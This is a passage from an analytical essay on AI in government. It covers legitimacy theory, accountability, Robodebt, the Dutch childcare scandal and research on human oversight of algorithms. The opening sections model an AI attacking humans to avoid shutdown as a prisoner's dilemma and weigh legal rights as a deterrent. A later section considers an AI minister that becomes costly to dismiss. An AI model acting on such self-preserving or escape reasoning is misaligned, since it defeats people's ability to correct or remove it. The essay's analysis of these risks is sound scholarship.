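| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. Humans do better by attacking either way, and the same holds for the AI. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

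Salib and Goldstein reject the obvious solutions. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little deterrence, because it already expects its owner to shut it down. A legal right not to be shut down would take from humans whatever it gave to AIs, so the AIs would expect humans to withdraw it later. A contract not to attack each other would be worthless, because a side that broke it and won would leave no court to enforce it.

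But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for some computing time. In the model, each side gets 1 if there is no deal and 3 if both keep their promises. Without a court, a side that takes what it was promised and gives nothing in return gets 5. With a court, that side has to pay damages and ends up with 2, so it does better by keeping its promise.

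Each deal earns a side only 3, but the two sides can keep making deals, and after 1,667 of them each has earned more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring. An attack ends all trade, so attacking a partner who means to go on trading is a mistake. Both sides could still attack each other, because a side that expects an attack does better by striking too. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would also help here, by signalling that humans intend to trade.

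They leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and write that including it would generally only mean more deals were needed. That is too optimistic. If each deal is worth *δ* times as much as the one before it, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. A side that discounts each successive deal by more than 0.06% will prefer to attack however many deals lie ahead. That limit is about 20% a year with one deal a day, which even a fairly impatient trader could stay under, but less than 1% a year with one deal a month. The discount also has to include the chance that trade will stop because people have nothing left to sell.

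Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to answer the worry about human labour. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 of billable time, so she pays an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers even if it could do the job better, because people don't need chips to live. If the AI were short of energy instead, the argument would fail, since people need energy too and the AI would do better to take theirs. They accept this, and also that trade would not restrain an AI able to defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself.

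Salib and Goldstein's evidence that trade prevents violence comes from relations between people. For example, Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. A survey of research that they cite found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But people can't copy themselves quickly, as AIs could, and Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to reproduce because unlimited copying could upset the incentives on which their argument relies.

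Salib and Goldstein make "no strong prediction" about political rights. If voting mainly decides how to divide public spending, giving AIs the vote would take from humans what it gave to AIs, and so would do little for peace. But AIs without a vote might fear that a future government would tax away everything they owned. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship face the same risk, yet few governments tax them that heavily, because the country would lose the benefits of dealing with them.

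Foreign companies show that a legal system can enforce someone's contracts for decades without giving them any share in government, which supports the case for the boundary. An AI that sues for breach of contract holds no governance role, because the judge makes the ruling. But the proposal doesn't require AI property rights. It permits people and firms to use AI, and a country could adopt it while treating every AI system as equipment. Whether rich AIs could turn their wealth into political power is a further problem.

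### Ohio's House Bill 469

By contrast, Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced by Republican state representative Thaddeus Claggett in September 2025, would declare all AI systems "nonsentient" and deny them any form of legal personhood. According to the text on the Ohio General Assembly website, it would also void any appointment of an AI as an officer, director or manager of a company or other legal entity. The legal news site FindLaw reports that the bill would also bar AI systems from owning a business or holding power of attorney, and make their creators responsible for any harm. The Ohio House of Representatives' page for the bill lists hearings in October and November 2025, but the bill has not left committee. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives has nearly the same provisions.

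The best reason for refusing AI legal personhood is that it keeps responsibility with people. In *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI*, Ramos, a former UNESCO official who oversaw the development of its recommendation on AI ethics, calls on governments never to grant personhood, so that a human or an institution always has to answer for what a system does. Otherwise, a firm could create an AI with its own bank account and direct accident victims to sue the AI, even if the account were empty. Salib and Goldstein would reply that the Ohio bill writes into law the conditions that make conflict rational. But their argument concerns systems that can plausibly escape control, and they class the models they discuss as too weak for that, so a state could refuse personhood now and reconsider later.

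The ban on company posts needs a different justification, because a company can appoint an AI director and still pay for any damage it causes. The proposal would let the owners of a private bakery have software run it, but Ohio's bill would not. The ban's reach is also unclear. A court could read "manager, or similar role" to cover software that sets shifts in a warehouse, since that is part of a manager's job. On a narrow reading, the owners could satisfy the ban by appointing a person who approved whatever the software recommended. Supporters of the boundary would want almost the reverse of this clause, which would bar AI from serving as a judge but allow it to run a business.

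### Private firms that write public rules

Stanger thinks the line between public and private power is already failing. In her account, the same company trains a leading AI model, owns the infrastructure it runs on, and can change the terms of access whenever it likes, while users can't take months of conversations and corrections to a competitor. She calls this authoritarian in structure, whatever the intentions of the people in charge. She compares the AI companies to the East India Company, a private firm that collected taxes, raised armies and administered justice for millions of people before the British Crown stepped in.

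Stanger doesn't trust companies to restrain themselves either. Facebook set up its Oversight Board in 2020 as a kind of supreme court for decisions about online speech, and its funding eventually passed $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the speech rules without consulting the board. Stanger also cites Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to offer its most capable model only to about 50 partners. She accepts that this may have been responsible, but objects that one company made such a consequential decision without public deliberation.

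The East India Company is a good argument against drawing the line by ownership, but a test based on function covers it, since taxing and judging are public functions whoever performs them. The cases of Facebook and Anthropic raise a different problem, because people made both decisions. A law that barred AI from every public office would have left Zuckerberg just as free to rewrite the rules, so the boundary offers little protection against human bosses with powerful technology. That is a reason to want other laws as well, and most of Stanger's remedies are of that kind. She wants users to be able to move their data between providers, as they can move a phone number between carriers, and local institutions such as public libraries to run their own AI systems.

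Her argument shows where a private service could turn into a public one. Today, someone whose AI provider closes their account loses something valuable but keeps their pension. If the government paid pensions only through that provider's assistant, closing the account would also cut off their pension. An AI that closed accounts on its own judgment would then hold a governance role, even if the company thought it was only enforcing its terms of service.

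## The argument from legitimacy

If an AI cut off someone's pension by mistake, better software could prevent the next mistake. But many supporters of the boundary would object even to an AI that made no mistakes, because they think that deciding well does not give anyone a right to rule. Amodei's comparison with efficient autocrats relies on the same idea. In full, the argument runs:

1. Anyone who holds coercive power over people must be able to justify it to them, and good results alone do not justify it.
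2. Only human rulers can do this, and only if they share the standing of the governed as equals, or if the governed have authorised them and can remove them.
3. An AI in office cannot meet this requirement.
4. So no AI should hold office, even if it would decide well.

If premise 2 includes the word "human", premise 3 is true by definition, but anyone who doubts the conclusion will reject premise 2. Without the word, premise 2 is close to what many philosophers of democracy believe, but premise 3 needs a defence, because voters could authorise and remove an AI too.

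### The philosophers behind the premises

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar defends premise 1. He argues that people should ask of any power what its holders use it for, how they use it, and whether they have a right to it. Suppose a ruler governs three people and always acts for good ends. If nothing forces the ruler to keep doing so, they still risk unjustified interference. They also rank below the ruler and do not govern themselves. A grave enough emergency can outweigh these complaints, but it doesn't remove them. Lazar concludes that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator.

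Lazar thinks the right to govern comes from the governed, who grant it through democratic procedures. His *Lecture I* (2024) applies this to Facebook's Oversight Board. He finds that the board's decisions often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but denies that it has authority to govern, because Facebook created it unilaterally. He compares authorisation to consent, which people can withdraw and which means little if they don't know what they are consenting to. If a town secretly picked a hundred litter constables by computer and kept no record, none of them could show a passer-by that they had any authority, and on Lazar's view they would have none.

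The part of premise 2 about equals comes from Thomas Christiano. People disagree about justice, and each has an interest in having their judgment respected. *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (Christiano 2011) argues that a society therefore has to treat its members as equals in a way they can all see, by giving everyone an equal say in making law, basic liberal rights and an economic minimum. This requirement also limits what a majority may do. An assembly that barred one innocent citizen from voting in a single election would have no authority for that decision, because it would have violated the equality that gives its decisions authority.

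Christiano's argument fits AI less well than it first seems to. He objects that a citizen who disregards a democratic law treats "myself like a god or the others like children", a line that the philosopher Jason Brennan quotes and attacks in *Judgments of Superiority* (2016), an extract from his book *Against Democracy*. If an AI ruled everyone, no citizen would have to stand above any other, and in that respect AI rule could look more equal than a parliament. One reply is that whoever built and adjusted the AI would stand above the rest. Another is that people under an AI would be equal only in that none of them ruled, which is not the same as having an equal say. The philosopher David Estlund describes democracy as "not freedom from subjection to others, but a particular pattern of subjection", in which each person is subject to the citizens collectively.

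The legal philosopher John Danaher provides most of the support for premise 3. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both. He models this argument on Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If good outcomes make a government legitimate, and some group is better at finding them, it seems to follow that this group should rule. Estlund resists this conclusion on the grounds that rulers must give reasons that the governed can understand. Danaher thinks algorithms are even less likely than experts to do this.

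Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space. The workers know that this saves room, but they can't find anything without the software. He thinks citizens need more than this kind of understanding when an algorithm picks people for tax audits. They don't need every technical detail, but they must be able to examine and challenge the factors the algorithm uses.

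None of these arguments is a case for a permanent ban. Lazar believes that institutions can already explain the most important things about a decision made with an opaque model, such as which rules and evidence were used and who authorised it. Danaher weighs lost participation against benefits such as catching tax evaders, and doubts that people should resist algorithmic government outright. He also worries about software that only advises, which the boundary permits. Supporters of the boundary therefore have to explain for themselves why a threat to legitimacy justifies a rule without exceptions.

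### Why the argument mostly spares business

Premise 1 is about coercion, so it doesn't apply to most economic uses of AI. A supermarket chain run by an AI can offer people jobs and groceries, but it can't fine them for refusing. Lazar also thinks that the questions of how power is exercised and by whom are easy to answer when a choice properly belongs to the person making it. A person has a lot of power over someone who is hopelessly in love with them, but doesn't need a fair procedure for deciding whether to return that love. Much the same seems true of a baker who lets software choose the flour.

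But people can govern without coercing anyone. In *Lecture I*, Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual city whose software makes every forbidden act impossible. Nobody there can steal, so nobody needs to punish thieves, and residents never decide whether to obey. They could still ask what gave the designers the right to choose what was possible. Lazar therefore holds that all governing must be justified, and he defines governing as settling, applying and enforcing the norms of an institution or community.

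Social networks govern in this sense, and Lazar argues that chatbots do too. Anthropic's first written principles for Claude overlapped, conflicted and were not ranked, so the model itself decided much of what users could do with it. Lazar also cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds employers to the same standards as states because both give orders backed by threats.

If premise 1 covers all of this, the argument condemns some private uses of AI that the boundary allows. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes a related complaint that private companies exercise "power without recognized authorship" when they set norms for speech and access. It treats legitimacy as a matter of public recognition, so the problem would disappear if people came to see a company's AI as a proper authority. For Lazar, public acceptance would not be enough without democratic authorisation.

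However, Lazar would keep these private systems and subject them to fair procedures and democratic authorisation. He thinks people gain too much from them to abolish them, and that online communities need rules that only such systems can enforce. His argument therefore leads to regulation in business, and supporters of the boundary must explain why it should lead to prohibition in government. They can point out that more is at stake in government and that people can't leave. Those are good reasons for a stricter standard, but an AI might still meet it.

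### Judging governments by results

The philosopher Richard Arneson rejects premise 1. In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003), he argues that when a democracy is legitimate, it is because it has better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* explains that, on this view, political equality matters only as far as it contributes to good outcomes. In *Authority Equality and Democracy*, Marmor finds the same implication in Joseph Raz's theory of authority. Raz holds, roughly, that people should follow an authority if they will probably do better that way than by relying on their own judgment.

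Suppose an AI health ministry would prevent 10,000 deaths a year that an elected minister would not. Anyone who still prefers the elected minister has to believe that having a say is worth those deaths. Lazar shows that people have a reason to overthrow a benevolent dictator, but he doesn't show that the reason is strong enough to justify accepting 10,000 deaths a year.

Arneson's test is harder for an AI to pass than this example suggests. The test compares whole ways of governing over time, so it has to count the chance that the AI later governs badly and nobody can replace it. People also need a way to measure the results. A health ministry judged by waiting times can shorten them by discouraging patients from joining the queue. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, thinks the argument from results is the best case for AI government but that it leads to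 a regress. Judging an AI by results requires good measures, and if the AI is far more able than its overseers, it may be the only one that can tell whether the measures are good.

The regress is a serious problem for some tasks and not for others. People can count deaths from measles without superhuman ability. But they disagree about what a good tax system would achieve, so an AI in charge of taxes would be choosing the standard as well as meeting it.

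In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), Brennan bases his case for competent rule on the rights of the governed. He argues that when the state imposes a high-stakes decision by force, competent and reasonable people must make it in a competent and reasonable way. Brennan thinks citizens can object to ignorant voters for the same reason a defendant can object to a jury that ignored the evidence. His principle refers to people, but an incompetent decision harms citizens just as much whoever makes it. And if an AI understands pensions better than any voter, saying so seems more like stating a fact than treating voters as children.

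Rost describes a superintelligent ruler as the logical extreme of Brennan's argument, but the competence principle doesn't go that far, because it only sets a minimum standard. A defendant has a right to a competent jury, not to the twelve cleverest people in the country. Similarly, a competent human minister satisfies the principle even if an AI would do better. Brennan's argument would favour the AI only if no available person were competent, which could happen if the economy became too complex for anyone to manage.

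### Judges and central bankers

Judges and central bankers hold a great deal of power without winning elections. A judge can strike down a law, and central bankers can raise interest rates enough that some people lose their homes. If premise 2 allows this, its defenders need to explain why it would exclude an AI that parliament appoints in the same way.

Parliaments keep central banks independent because politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy in the short term and let inflation rise later. But they keep some checks on the bank. According to Rost, it publishes its minutes, its leaders testify to legislators, and politicians choose the leaders' successors. Legislators, helped by staff economists, can tell whether the bank has met its inflation target. Voters authorise the bank, and can remove its leaders, through the legislators they elect.

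An AI could occupy the same position. Parliament could give it an inflation target of 2%, read its minutes, question it and replace it with another model if it failed. Rost thinks these checks would all fail if the AI were far more able than its overseers. A human central bank can be secretive and still have to satisfy a committee that understands monetary policy. But if legislators can't judge the AI's performance for themselves, they learn little from its minutes and testimony and don't know when to replace it.

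This is partly true by definition, because Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" only when it is so large that overseers cannot judge for themselves. It is an open question how capable an AI central banker would have to be before that happened. Legislators could still look up the inflation rate, though they might not be able to tell how much of it the AI had caused.

Christiano defends courts on different grounds. He thinks a court may legitimately strike down laws if it reliably blocks those that violate public equality and reliably leaves the others alone. He isn't sure that American courts pass this test. Even when a court is right to overturn a law, he thinks it would have been better if the assembly had decided properly.

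That test concerns results and doesn't require judges to be human. An AI constitutional court that met both conditions more reliably than the present judges would seem to pass, which is a problem for anyone relying on Christiano to support a ban. Supporters of the boundary could reply that citizens must be able to see that they are being treated as equals, but that requirement would rule out only an AI whose judgments citizens couldn't follow.

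### An elected AI finance minister

Voters in Cheyenne rejected Victor Miller and his chatbot, but other voters might choose differently. Suppose a country votes by 60% to 40% to make an AI its finance minister. The AI sets taxes and divides spending within a total that parliament sets, and it publishes reasons for its decisions that an ordinary voter can follow. A simple majority in any later referendum can dismiss it. The ministry keeps its human staff, so a human minister could take over the next morning.

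This minister meets all of Lazar's conditions. The community knew what it was authorising and can change its mind. Every citizen had one vote and can expect another, so Christiano's requirement of an equal say is met too. The 40% have a minister they opposed, but so do the losers of any election. If premise 2 requires only authorisation and removal, premise 3 is false here, and the argument then depends on the claim that rulers must be human.

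One argument for requiring a human minister is that she pays the taxes she sets, can go to prison for stealing them, and becomes an ordinary citizen when she leaves office. But these facts matter largely because they give her a reason to govern well and give voters some control over her, and these voters already have some control over the AI. Another argument is that a people has no right to vote away its self-government, just as nobody may sell themselves into slavery. This is a good objection to a referendum that abolishes all later votes, but a decision that any later majority can reverse gives up much less self-government.

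An AI minister's reasoning might become too complex for people to follow. Rost distinguishes two possible reasons: people may lack the tools to inspect it, or it may exceed human understanding even when fully visible. Better tools would solve only the first problem. Most voters can't follow a human minister's budget either, but opposition politicians and economists can, and they warn everyone else. If none of them could follow the AI's reasoning, voters could still dismiss the AI but would not know when they should.

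This change makes premise 3 true without relying on the fact that the minister isn't human. Premise 1 requires the AI to justify its power to the people under it, and it can no longer do that. Those people lose something even if the AI's budgets are excellent. Lazar compares a person who follows a horoscope in everything and happens to do well with one who makes the same choices for reasons they understand. Only the second is really running their own life, and he thinks the same is true of a community.

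Voters could try to judge the minister by its record, which Rost considers the most promising route to legitimacy. But they would need some idea of what would have happened under a different minister, which is hard to know because a finance minister changes the whole economy at once. The minister could also make its record look good for ten years by neglecting bridge maintenance. Personal AI assistants might explain its decisions, but Danaher doubts that this would give people back much control. When he wrote, teams of humans and computers played the best chess, and strong human players could be a liability because they second-guessed the computer too often. Voters might likewise learn to defer to their assistants, which they couldn't check either.

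*Now suppose voters can follow the reasoning, but dismissing the AI becomes costly.* After ten years the ministry's human staff have left, and every agency makes its payments through the AI. Replacing it would cost €10 billion in lost revenue and emergency repairs. A majority that cares only about the money and looks four years ahead will put up with any policy that costs it less than €2.5 billion a year, because dismissal would cost more. It had no reason to put up with such policies in the original version, where dismissal was free. The AI gains this freedom even if it never tries to make itself hard to replace.

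This case fails the removal requirement in premise 2. Voters authorised the minister and understand what it is doing, but their right to dismiss it is mostly nominal. Rost says the same of any override that people lack the practical capacity to use. This failure is a matter of degree, though, and a country could limit it by paying human staff to stay in practice and by holding a fresh vote every few years. The difficulty of dismissal is therefore a better argument for such conditions than for a ban. Rost warns that conditions tend to weaken, because legislators who see an AI succeed will keep giving it more to do, and each step will have democratic approval.

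Supporters of a ban could also use Rost's point that an AI that governs better because it thinks in ways people can't will lose that advantage once it has to reason in ways they can follow. This would prevent an AI from being both much better than a human minister and legitimate only if it had no other major advantages. But it could also read every file, answer within a minute and refuse every bribe, while giving reasons that a clerk could check. If voters could also dismiss it easily, the only objection left in the argument from legitimacy would be that it isn't human.

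## The argument from accountability, and whether human sign-off secures it

The argument from accountability is meant to explain why it should matter that an AI minister isn't human, even if it gives clear reasons and voters can dismiss it. When the state refuses a pension or takes someone's money, somebody must be able to explain the decision, take the blame if it was wrong, and lose their post if it was bad enough. Proponents conclude that no AI should make such decisions, because no AI can take blame in the relevant sense.

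The argument from accountability rests mostly on blame. An AI system has no money, career or reputation to lose when a court condemns it, and few victims would feel that a ministry had done them justice by deleting some software. The argument is weaker on explanation and removal. A language model can write out the reasons for a refusal more fully than a tired official would, though those may not be the reasons that produced the refusal. Removing the model may take only a change of supplier, while removing a bad judge can take years.

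Officials face consequences for their mistakes partly so that they will be careful. Developers can make an AI careful by training it, and Salib and Goldstein would even let courts take damages from AIs that own property. But a ministry will only retrain its system if it cares about the system's mistakes. If wrongful refusals save money, somebody has to press the people in charge to correct them. This is a strong reason to hold ministers responsible for their machines, but a weaker reason to keep machines out of office, because a minister could answer for a machine's decisions as she does for a clerk's.

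People whom the state has wronged also want someone to face them and admit it. An apology means something when it comes from a person who could have acted differently and who loses something by apologizing. An AI can produce the same words without losing anything. This part of the argument would still hold however much the technology improved, as long as AIs had nothing to lose.

### The responsibility gap

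In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only as far as they can control it and predict what it will do. If a machine keeps learning while in use, its maker and operator may be unable to do either, in which case nobody can fairly be blamed for what it does. Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), concluding that using them in war would be wrong because nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths they caused. Supporters of the boundary can apply the same argument to government.

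The usual reply is that people often answer for things they neither controlled nor foresaw. Ministers answer to parliament for clerks they have never met, and a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite that surprised him. A law could likewise make a minister answer for every decision of her ministry's AI, and make the vendor pay for defects. That would settle who pays compensation and who resigns. It would do less to explain individual decisions, since the minister could say why she bought the system but perhaps not why it turned down a particular claimant.

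The reply also assumes that blame will reach the people with power. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes what happened after Detroit police arrested the wrong man, who was Black, because of a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. People were held responsible, but they were the ones with the least control over the system. Green thinks the chief and the vendors bore more of the responsibility, because they had chosen to use it.

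### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services developed it and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Entitlement depended on fortnightly earnings, but the scheme used tax records that showed annual income. It spread that income evenly across the year, compared the average with what people had reported while on benefits, and treated any excess as undeclared income. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, thought "they can't possibly have done that" when he first suspected this in 2017, he told ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

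Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, 13 fortnights, and claims no benefits. Then she loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing, truthfully reports no income, and receives a benefit of A$550 a fortnight. Suppose also, to simplify the real rules, that a claimant can earn A$150 a fortnight with no reduction in benefit and loses 60 cents of benefit for each dollar above that.

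Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income her benefit would fall by 0.6 × (1,000 − 150) = A$510, to A$40. The scheme would therefore calculate that she had been overpaid A$510 in each of 13 fortnights and owed A$6,630, when in fact she owes nothing. The calculation would have been right only if she had earned the same amount all year. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Whiteford points out that steady earnings are especially unlikely for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

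Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government used Robodebt to raise A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is roughly A$4,000 each. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases while the scheme carried on. Mothers told the royal commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes the commission's finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

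The false debts came from human policy. Dividing by 26 doesn't require AI, and a clerk doing it by hand would have got the same A$6,630. Officials chose to treat the average as proof and to leave recipients to disprove it, often with payslips from years earlier. Automation let the department pursue far more cases. Staff checking discrepancies by hand had been reviewing about 20,000 cases a year, and the new system could start about that many in a week.

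A ban on AI in governance roles would not have stopped any of this. The computer applied a formula that people had chosen, so it was doing clerical work under the definition used here, even though the formula was unlawful. The people who chose it could at least be held accountable. The commission heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), and in 2024 a separate inquiry found that twelve current and former public servants had broken the public service's code of conduct. If an AI had devised the formula, investigators could have read its logs, but they could have disciplined only the people who trusted it. Still, accountability took nine years, even though humans were in charge throughout.

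### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance, based on what they expect to earn and spend, and reclaims any excess later. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to decide which applications its staff should check. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, an investigation by the Dutch data protection regulator (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), explains how the model worked. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each new application with these examples on a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and gave the application a risk score between 0 and 1. One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Being foreign raised the score, though not enough by itself to make it high. The regulator found this use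 of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

Each month the model sent the applications with the highest scores to officials, who could ask parents for evidence. It did not refuse any applications itself. PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023), which the authorities commissioned, counted the outcomes of these referrals for childcare benefit between 2014 and 2019.

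| Outcome | Applications | Share of those selected |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for a high score | 26,054 | 100% |
| Investigated | 20,650 | 79% |
| Benefit lowered | 16,336 | 63% |
| Benefit raised | 1,814 | 7% |
| Applicant added to a fraud register | 1,208 | 5% |
| Applicant labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence | 2,751 | 11% |

PwC could not establish how many of the entries in the last two rows resulted from the high score. It is hard to tell whether 63% is a good hit rate without a comparison group of randomly chosen applications. The officials knew that every file they reviewed had scored high, though they saw neither the score nor the reasons for it. Several staff told PwC that reviewers may have searched the evidence extra carefully for the risk, to confirm the score. Staff also kept adding new incorrect applications to the training data, so a reviewer's suspicion could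 affect later scores.

The worst harm came after the review. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials could label parents as fraudsters however small the mistake. One missing signature, or one late payment of their own share of the fees, was enough for the authority to reclaim everything it had paid. A parent with a fraud label who owed more than €3,000 automatically received a second label, for intent or gross negligence, and lost the right to repay in instalments. The authority also had to recover enough to cover the cost of its fraud detection, and some families lost their homes.

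Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

Amnesty says that selection by the model immediately suspended a family's benefit, while PwC says the scores did not directly stop anyone's payments. The regulator's account helps to reconcile them. A high score could delay a new application, or a change to an existing one, until an official dealt with it. That delay was the only thing the model did to people by itself. It was a small exercise of decision authority, because the model's own score was the reason for the delay.

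By mid-2021, 42,000 parents and carers had come forward as victims. The model could have selected at most 62% of them for individual checks, even if every childcare application it picked had come from a different victim. The true share was probably much lower, since the harsh enforcement began in 2011, before the model existed. Random selection followed by the same rules would also have ruined families, whereas under lenient rules most parents with a high score would have faced a delay and some paperwork. The model itself made foreign parents more likely to enter the process, in a way they could not see.

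The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the government promised wrongly accused parents at least €30,000 each. The regulator fined the tax office €2.75 million over the benefits case and the finance ministry another €3.7 million for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, according to Dutch News' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). The Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision* reports that a later parliamentary inquiry blamed the government, parliament and the courts. But the resignation did not repair the system. The regulator wrote in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed", according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

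### Does human sign-off work?

Governments usually answer worries about accountability by requiring human sign-off or similar oversight. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. He argues that almost all the evidence is against these policies, because people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong.

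Human reviewers sometimes trust an algorithm too much and sometimes override it badly. In one study, police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule a risk score that recommends release, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Explanations can make it worse, because people trust a wrong recommendation more when it comes with reasons.

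The best evidence on the other side comes from a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when the tool had miscalculated it, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with other information about the family. The Dutch reviewers also had files to consult, but they had been given a hint that something in each file was wrong.

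Human review can add more errors than it removes. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer catches 40% of the mistakes but also overturns 4% of the 950 correct decisions. She fixes 20 decisions and spoils 38, so the agency ends up with 68 errors instead of 50. In general, review improves accuracy only when *ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *w* is the share of correct decisions she wrongly overturns. If *c* is 40%, *w* must stay below 2.1% when *e* is 5%, and below 0.4% if the AI improves until *e* is 1%.

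An agency might still accept some extra mistakes if they mostly consisted of paying people slightly too much. But as AI improves, sign-off becomes harder to defend as quality control. *Judge AI* (2026) already reports an experiment in which a language model applied the law more accurately than human judges. Supporters of sign-off must then argue that a person should answer for the decision, which only works if that person really made it.

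Green's second complaint is that sign-off shifts blame to the human reviewer. An agency can praise an algorithm's precision when buying it, then blame the reviewer when the algorithm fails. Austria's employment service called its algorithm objective and precise, but described it as only a "second opinion" when critics objected. The reviewer in such a system is there to take the blame and has little power to change anything.

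### Experiments on officials and on language models

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people in the Netherlands defer to algorithms more than to human experts. They gave participants a prediction that other evidence called into question, and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert. The second experiment also tested *selective adherence*, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype and ignoring it otherwise. Participants did this about equally with both kinds of adviser.

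A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no greater deference to the algorithm than to a human expert, and no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it soon after the childcare scandal and suspect that the officials had become more alert to discrimination. That is encouraging if the alertness lasts. But the comparison doesn't show that people review algorithms well, because someone can defer too much to both equally.

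*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also found little blind deference. The 1,592 members of the American public it tested followed wrong algorithmic advice in 9.0% of trials, and West Point cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. As reviewers, the cadets would therefore have approved bad decisions less often than the public, but they would still have rejected some good ones.

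A language model's answer may be harder to review than a risk score, because the model also generates arguments for it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Explanations made them rely more on Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Links to sources and visible contradictions in an explanation reduced reliance on wrong answers. An official who receives a fluent, consistent but false account of a claimant's file would have neither sources to check nor contradictions to notice.

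Expertise may not be enough protection. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six cases to diagnose with a language model's advice. Doctors whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases scored about 73%, against 85% for those whose advice contained none. This result may not apply to officials deciding claims, since the patients were invented and nobody in these last three experiments had to defend a decision to the person it affected. That could matter, because research reviewed in *Computer Says No* (2021) found that people check a decision more thoroughly when they expect to answer for it.

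### "Solely" automated decisions in law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions, for example where a national law authorises the automation and includes safeguards. Read literally, "solely" would let an agency avoid the rule by paying someone to click "approve". Britain's data protection regulator has said that the article still applies when a person merely rubber-stamps the decision, but a regulator then has to show that the person did nothing more.

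The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score estimating how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA told her roughly how its scoring worked but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bank could say that a person had decided, SCHUFA could say that it had only calculated a score, and the woman could not use Article 22 against either.

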